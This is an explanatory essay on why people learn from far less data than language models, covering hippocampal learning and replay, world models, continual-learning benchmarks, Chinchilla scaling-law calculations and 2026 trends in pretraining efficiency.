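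Experiments on mice suggest how the hippocampus learns so quickly. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Bittner and colleagues reported in 2017 that a place cell could acquire its spot in a single trial. A long burst of activity strengthened the inputs that arrived within a few seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists call this process behavioural time-scale plasticity. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds, so one burst can tie a neuron to a whole stretch of track. Ordinary spike-timing rules work over a few hundredths of a second and usually need dozens of repetitions.

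*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* adds that feedback from the cortex directs this learning, and that calcium-driven electrical events in the neuron's outer dendrites carry it out. The paper describes an artificial network based on the same principle, in which each neuron calculates its error in its own dendrites. The network learned across several layers, so a mechanism found in the hippocampus could also help with credit assignment. The evidence for one-trial learning in single place cells is strong, but the idea that the same process stores a person's memory of a car crash is an inference from mice.

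The hippocampus can learn in one trial, but the cortex learns slowly. A 1995 theory by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly explains why. The cortex stores many memories in the same synapses, so a large change made for one event would damage the memories of others. The hippocampus keeps events separate and passes them gradually to the cortex, which learns what they have in common.

A language model has a rough equivalent of this arrangement. Its parameters change slowly over trillions of tokens, and its input holds new information as soon as it arrives. The input is more exact than the hippocampus, because the model can quote a document word for word after reading it once. But in ordinary use, nothing moves useful information from the input into the parameters. Developers can do this by training the model further, and test-time training is meant to automate this by adjusting the model's parameters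 or memory during use.

### Replay

In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton found that place cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings showed that whole routes replay in order, up to about 20 times faster than the rat ran them. Replay also appears to matter for memory. In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues used small electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Feng and Du present the standard view that sleep replay transfers memories from the hippocampus to the cortex for long-term storage. This transfer is harder to observe than replay because researchers have to follow the same memory in two parts of the brain over days or weeks.

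Machines use replay heavily. A program DeepMind published in 2015 learned to play Atari games by storing its most recent million frames and training on random samples from them. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would skew its learning toward whatever was happening at the time. Mixing old and new frames avoids this. The network that learned words from recordings of babies used a similar kind of replay.

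Replay lets a learner get more from each experience, but machines use it far more than people probably can. A person who replayed their day at 20 times normal speed throughout eight hours of sleep would repeat their 16 waking hours ten times. Replay comes in short bursts, so the real number is probably much lower. ELC-BERT, the first winner of the BabyLM competition, went through its training text more than 450 times.

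The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as when working hard, which leaves plenty of power for replay. Toyoizumi and colleagues suggest that brains may save energy during demanding activity by making the most of "rest-like" background processes. If they are right, some of the 20 watts that the brain uses during rest or sleep goes toward learning from the day.

### Practising in an imagined world

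Replay repeats past experience, while a world model, a learned simulation of an environment, can also predict things that haven't happened. Brains seem to do something similar. In 2007 Johnson and Redish found that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, its place cells sometimes fired as if the rat were running down one path and then the other. This is consistent with planning, but we can't tell from the recordings whether the rat was comparing the two paths.

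The best-known machine version is Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Dreamer learns in a cycle:

1. One network learns to turn each screen into a short list of numbers, and to predict how the list will change after each action and what reward will follow.
2. Starting from a recorded moment, the program chooses actions and uses the predictions to build an imagined sequence of events.
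3. A network called the critic learns to estimate how good each situation is, and a network called the actor learns to choose actions that lead to better ones.
4. The program uses the improved actor in the real environment and records what happens.

DreamerV3 (2023) matched or beat specialised programs on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without examples of human play. A player has to make thousands of decisions before reaching a diamond, and gets little reward on the way.

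Dreamer 4 (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, leaves out the fourth step. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, about five months of a person's waking hours, and practised only in its own simulation. It was the first program to get diamonds in this way, though only in a small minority of attempts. It also did much better than earlier programs that imitated 100 times as much recorded play. Given the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A future program might therefore learn how the world works from ordinary video and only a little data about actions.

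### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model to plan. Before each move, it simulates a limited number of possible actions and looks further ahead along the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old recordings with its latest model, which can find better moves than the ones it made at the time.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, allowing about two hours of play on each. Researchers usually convert Atari scores to a scale on which random play scores 0 and a standard human tester scores 1. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 on this scale, with a median of 1.29. The average is so high partly because the program won some games by enormous margins:

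| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In nine others, including Alien, Seaquest, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway, the human tester beat every learning program that Wang and colleagues compared. The program does best in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. People do best in games that involve exploring a maze, waiting for the right moment or working for a long time before scoring, where it helps to know what doors and corridors are for.

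World models have since moved beyond games. Waymo built one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, and uses it to produce artificial camera and laser-scanner data for training its driving software. Tesla trains its software in a simulation learned from its customers' driving videos. AI companies have also used simulated customers to train language models to hold conversations. But nobody has shown a world model general enough to train a language model on everything it does. Companies don't need one for many of a language model's tasks, such as writing code, because running a program takes less computing and is more accurate than having a model predict the result.

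World models also tend to predict one small step at a time. A person planning a trip thinks "take the train, then walk" without imagining each footstep, but few programs can vary the size of their planning steps this way.

### Does imagined experience count?

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when comparing people with machines. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, in one case over 40 million games. Byrnes says that even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its own simulation, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. He also points out that a person who plays chess in their head isn't paying attention to the world, so imagination replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

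The objection is fair when the aim is to compare how people and machines learn. EfficientZero V2's two hours exclude a huge amount of simulated play, while a human tester can imagine only a few possible futures for each move. The objection matters less to an engineer whose robot breaks something whenever it makes a mistake, because real experience is scarce and simulated experience requires only computing.

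People may imagine more than they notice. Another participant in the discussion thought the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, but Byrnes found this implausible. Sleep also weakens Byrnes's point about attention, since a sleeping person takes in little from the world. Still, replay at 20 times normal speed would give a person years of extra experience in a lifetime, far less than the thousands of years some programs get. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years of recorded human play and 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in under a year.

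### Choosing what to learn from

People also learn efficiently because they choose much of their own data. Suppose a cook wants to find the temperature at which a syrup burns, and knows only that it lies within a 100-degree range. If the cook heats each pan to the middle of the remaining range, each result halves that range, and seven pans narrow it to less than one degree. If someone else picks the temperatures at random, it takes about 200 pans to do as well. Machine learning researchers call the cook's method active learning.

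In real life, animals choose what they see partly by moving. In 1963 Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around, and a harness connected it to a basket that carried the other, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth and to put out their paws when lowered toward a surface, but the carried kittens at first did not. The experiment used only ten pairs, but it is good evidence that seeing the results of one's own movements teaches something that the same images alone do not.

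Pretraining a language model is closer to passive learning. The model reads text that other people wrote, in an order it doesn't choose, and it can already predict much of that text well. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own attempts, including its mistakes, which is one reason AI companies now use it so much. In on-policy distillation, a model writes answers and a stronger model shows how it would have continued them.

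Curiosity rewards also influence which data a program gets, but less precisely than a good question does. Current models can generate good questions in familiar fields, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. A child, by contrast, has to work out what to ask about a mostly unfamiliar world.

### Why networks forget

Machines are weakest at continual learning, which means learning one thing after another without forgetting what they learned before. A neural network trained on a new task can almost completely lose its ability to do an old one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, to research from 1989.

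A small example shows why learning a new task can make a network forget an old one. Suppose a network multiplies one input by a parameter A and another by a parameter B, and adds the results. In its first task, both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 2, so setting A and B to 1 works. In a new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the answer should be 0. Only A affects the output there, so training lowers A to 0 and leaves B at 1. The network now solves the new task but answers 1 instead of 2 on the old one. Setting A to 0 and B to 2 would solve both, and training on a mixture of the two tasks would find that solution.

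Mixing in old examples is therefore a standard remedy, and it resembles what the hippocampus may do for the cortex during sleep. Other methods protect the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, add new units for each task, or keep a trained network fixed and train only a small set of additional parameters.

Continual learning methods work well enough for some narrow jobs. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested them on maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain the model from scratch each time. Continual learning predicted failures better than the alternatives, including separate models for each configuration, and reduced measures of maintenance cost by more than 40 per cent.

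### Learning on the job

A language model has far more to forget, so companies usually keep its parameters fixed while people use it and let it learn by saving notes or past conversations. Several tests in 2026 measured how well this works. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of related problems in six fields. In one field, a model answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scored higher if it used fewer queries. A model that remembered what the labels meant could answer later questions much faster. Halfway through, the database changed, and some of what the model had learned became wrong.

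Asawa and colleagues ran each model both with its past experience and without it, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A model that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best result in the test, 25.4 per cent, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in its input. Systems designed to manage memory did worse. One of them, which kept a "playbook" of lessons, gained only 8.6 per cent and cost more than any other system. Models also tended to stick to early conclusions even after feedback showed they were wrong.

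Newer models still showed large weaknesses in later tests. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to unlock the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even though it received feedback and a second try after a failure.

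Those scores make the agent look less capable than it is, because failing one assignment rules out the later ones. An agent that passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached would get similar scores. The scores also combine learning with ordinary ability, since an agent could fail a hard assignment even if it remembered everything from the earlier ones. Across 17 systems, feedback and a second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

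Notes can still help a weaker model a great deal. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the model Mistral Large solved 6.4 per cent of 97 hard tasks without a memory, 10.3 per cent with notes from its own experience and 17.0 per cent with notes from instruction. With notes from a stronger model, it solved 28.9 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out what to write down. The gains were also unreliable. Mistral Large solved 3.1 per cent of the tasks on all four attempts, with or without its own notes.

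Patel argues that written notes can't replace practice. He imagines a saxophone teacher whose students each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played. He thinks nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The blogger thezvi replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model, unlike a student, can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, use tools and retry from exactly the same starting point as often as necessary. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. He thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree.

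Evidence from 2026 suggests that whether a model must change its parameters to keep learning depends on what it has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested models on new subjects, on facts that had changed since their training, and on long tasks in which information accumulates. Compressing the history in the input made models cheaper to run but hardly improved their ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use, which changes the parameters, was best at keeping up with changed facts but worked badly when the reward signal was unreliable.

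## Making up for scarce data with larger models and more computing

Brains may also need less data because they are so large. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same skill. If size explained the whole difference in data needs, developers could eliminate it by building bigger models.

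### The Chinchilla law

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3.

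Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because even that predictor can't always guess the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data.

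The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took as much computing to train as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts. The published constants fitted these results badly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, they give a total loss of 1.97, of which 0.081 comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited training data. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 14 per cent.

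### What an infinitely large model would save

The law can show how much data a developer could save by adding parameters. The calculation starts from the compute-optimal split, the division of a computing budget between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this split with calculus, but small percentage changes give the same answer:

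1. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of N and D. Adding 1 per cent more parameters means using 1 per cent fewer tokens.
2. The extra parameters cut the size term, A/N^α, by about α per cent of its value. The missing tokens raise the data term, B/D^β, by about β per cent. At the best split these changes cancel out, so the size term is β/α times the data term.
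3. With infinitely many parameters, the size term would be zero. The data term could then grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value without changing the loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the model could reach the same loss with its tokens divided by (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The saving in data is 8.5-fold with the original exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, and 7.1-fold with the corrected ones. Chinchilla was slightly smaller than it would be under the best split of computing between model size and data, so an infinitely large version would need 7.4 times fewer tokens, or about 190 billion. That is still 700 times the 270 million or so that a person hears and reads by adulthood.

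In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that making models larger reduces the data they need roughly tenfold. He concludes that size can't explain why people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do, and he thinks people must be on a different scaling curve.

A finite model could achieve most of the saving in data. By the corrected law, a model with 100 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla after training on about 210 billion tokens, 6.6 times fewer than Chinchilla used. But it would use every parameter for every token, so its training would take about 215 times as many FLOPs. At Sharma's figure of 1 trillion FLOPs per joule in real use, the energy would rise from about 160 megawatt-hours to 35,000, as much as 10,000 brains use in their first 20 years.

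Patel's calculation may understate the saving for models that read far more text than the compute-optimal split recommends. Developers often train this way because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense. For such a model, the size term is nearly six times the data term, and removing it would save about 180-fold. The human advantage would then shrink from 38,000–375,000-fold to 200–2,000-fold.

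The 180-fold saving can't apply to every model, though. Under the corrected law, the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what a model with 5 trillion parameters gets from 100 trillion tokens. A model 100 times overtrained on the same text would have only 50 billion parameters.

### Does the law apply to a brain?

Defenders of the size explanation reply that the brain is an extreme case, since a person gets fewer than three tokens for every million synapses. Unlike AI companies, which are usually short of computing, animals are short of data because their lives are short, so evolution would have favored a huge network and a learning method to suit it.

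No experiment has come close to that ratio. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the runs available for refitting the Chinchilla law covered 57 million to 16 billion parameters and 245 million to 318 billion tokens. A person's 270 million tokens are just above the bottom of this range, but 100 trillion synapses are about 6,000 times the number of parameters in the largest model.

The evidence closest to the brain's case doesn't favour larger models. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, five models had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar computing budgets. Nobody knows why, and Besiroglu and colleagues left these models out of their main fit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the law for limited data, in which extra parameters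 count for less and less once a model has more than the number that suits the available text. For 270 million tokens, that number would be around 13 million, and a brain has over 7 million times as many synapses.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when a model has far too many or too few parameters for its data. They corrected this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power k before adding E:

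L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

In their own training runs, this cut the average error on the largest models with the most data from 5.2 per cent to 0.7. Two models have the same loss under this law when their sums inside the brackets are equal, so the formula for the saving stays the same:

| Fitted constants | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold |
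| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, on an earlier set of 404 runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, on their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

A synapse may also not be equivalent to one parameter. Imitating a single cortical neuron can take a network of several layers, so a synapse might be equivalent to many parameters. But many synapses may be redundant or do nothing for language. The exact number hardly matters if the scaling law holds, because even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by less than tenfold compared with the best split between parameters and data.

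All these laws compare models at the same loss, but a person doesn't predict legal documents in dozens of languages as well as a leading model does. A fairer question is what loss a network of the brain's size would reach on a person's data. The corrected law gives a loss of 3.5, or a typical probability of 2.9 per cent for the correct next token, about a fifth of Chinchilla's. A person who had learned language that badly could hardly hold a conversation. So the brain's size can explain its efficiency only if size improves the brain's learning much more than it improves that of today's language models, or if other experience and inborn priors make up the difference.

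### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also save data without making a model much larger, most simply by training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over a text lower the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much fresh text. Further passes help less and less. Repetition doesn't save energy, because four passes take about as much as one pass over the fresh text.

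In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on patterns from cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell changes step by step according to its neighbours. Small neural networks supplied the rules, and each sequence came from a different random rule. To predict the next step, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps. Lee and colleagues used data compression to filter out patterns that were too simple or too chaotic.

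After this course of only 164 million tokens, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters predicted ordinary text up to 6 per cent better and learned up to 1.6 times faster. A course of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers. The course probably taught the models a general tendency to look for rules in their input, a prior that contains no facts about the world.

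This method saves data and energy. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters trains on 60 billion tokens, so the extra course adds about 0.3 per cent. But a 1.6-fold saving is tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues described in 2025, uses more computing to get more from a fixed collection of text:

1. A program finds pairs of documents with similar content.
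2. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other.
3. That model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and developers mix them into the training text.

An ordinary language model learns which words go together within a document. This method also teaches it that different documents can express the same idea, such as a news report and a textbook passage about the same discovery. Yang and colleagues tested it on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. The models did better than ones trained repeatedly on the original text. In answering questions, they achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that came from training on 20 times as much real text.

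The extra energy goes to finding the pairs, training the writing model and generating the new text. If the writing model is as large as the model being trained, generating each synthetic token adds about a third to the FLOPs needed to train on it, not counting the search for pairs.

Most methods that greatly reduce the need for data replace experience with computing, as bigger networks, synthetic text and the simulated practice of game-playing programs do. A brain also has an enormous network and replays its experience, but it runs on 20 watts.

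### Companies founded to need less data

Some investors are funding more radical changes. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build AI that learns from far less data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. Its researchers are considering new training goals and may replace gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its error.

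Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation and was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. He wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Even then, a leading model would read 100 billion to a trillion tokens, about 400 to 4,000 times as many as a person. The Decoder mentions no results from either company, so for now these figures are goals.

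### Did models start using data better in 2026?

Recent figures from OpenAI could be a sign that pretraining has become more efficient. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported how well the company's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

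Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 of these models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Steady growth in size and data would not produce this pattern. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in computing removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so progress should slow down. But the chart plots loss against release date and omits how much text each model was trained on, so it can't show whether models learned more from each token.

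gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. In the spring of 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and then trained on computing capacity that it had not been able to use before. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks other explanations have to beat it.

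OpenAI's figures fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity, and that the steep gains began with GPT-5.3. His reasons for caution include the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

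Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, adds that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A lower loss is therefore only part of what makes a model more capable.

Patel and Han have more direct evidence on where earlier progress came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better text cut the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better models cut it only 3.7-fold.

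The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, and some use a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. These changes improve the choice of training text more than how models learn from it. Patel and Han also warn that good filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They didn't test synthetic data.

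In June, Patel thought it wasn't clear whether sample efficiency had improved much in recent years. OpenAI's figures don't settle the question, because a company would have to publish the loss of old and new training methods on the same text, at the same model size.

### When the data gap matters

Patel also argues that the gap may matter little commercially. A person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent developer would not live long enough to be worth training. But a company can train a model this way and spread the cost over billions of sessions, as it does with the energy.

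Inefficient training is easier to afford when people use the resulting skill often. Suppose that teaching a model a skill takes 300 experts working for a year at $100,000 each, or $30 million in total. If people use the skill a billion times before the company replaces the model, the training costs 3 cents per use. If they use it only 10,000 times, it costs $3,000 per use, and training a person would probably be cheaper.

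Data for rare tasks may also be unavailable at any price. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, an AI company would have about 300 years of experience within four months. If a person takes three years to learn the job, a model could need 100 times as much experience as a person and still learn it. But when only one person does a job, four months of recording gives four months of experience. Companies may also refuse to share their data, because their staff's knowledge often sets them apart from competitors.

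Models also have trouble learning new ideas. A model understands the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of explanations, discussions and programs, of which the original paper is only a tiny part. When an AI system invents a technique, no such material exists. The system could write it, but this takes computing, and models often learn less well from text written by AI than from text written by people.

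These problems affect the AI companies' plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers improve sample efficiency. Patel doubts that people have thought clearly about what such rapid progress would look like if it started from today's language models. He also notes that software engineers often face problems far from anything in the training data. He expects demand for engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will complement their work.

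Forethought is more optimistic about the plan, because the human brain proves that efficient learning is possible and because learning methods often carry over to new fields even when trained networks do not. AlphaZero's method, for example, learned both chess and Go, although a program that has mastered chess can't play Go. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. Still, it would be surprised if a shortage of data more than doubled the time AI systems need to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.
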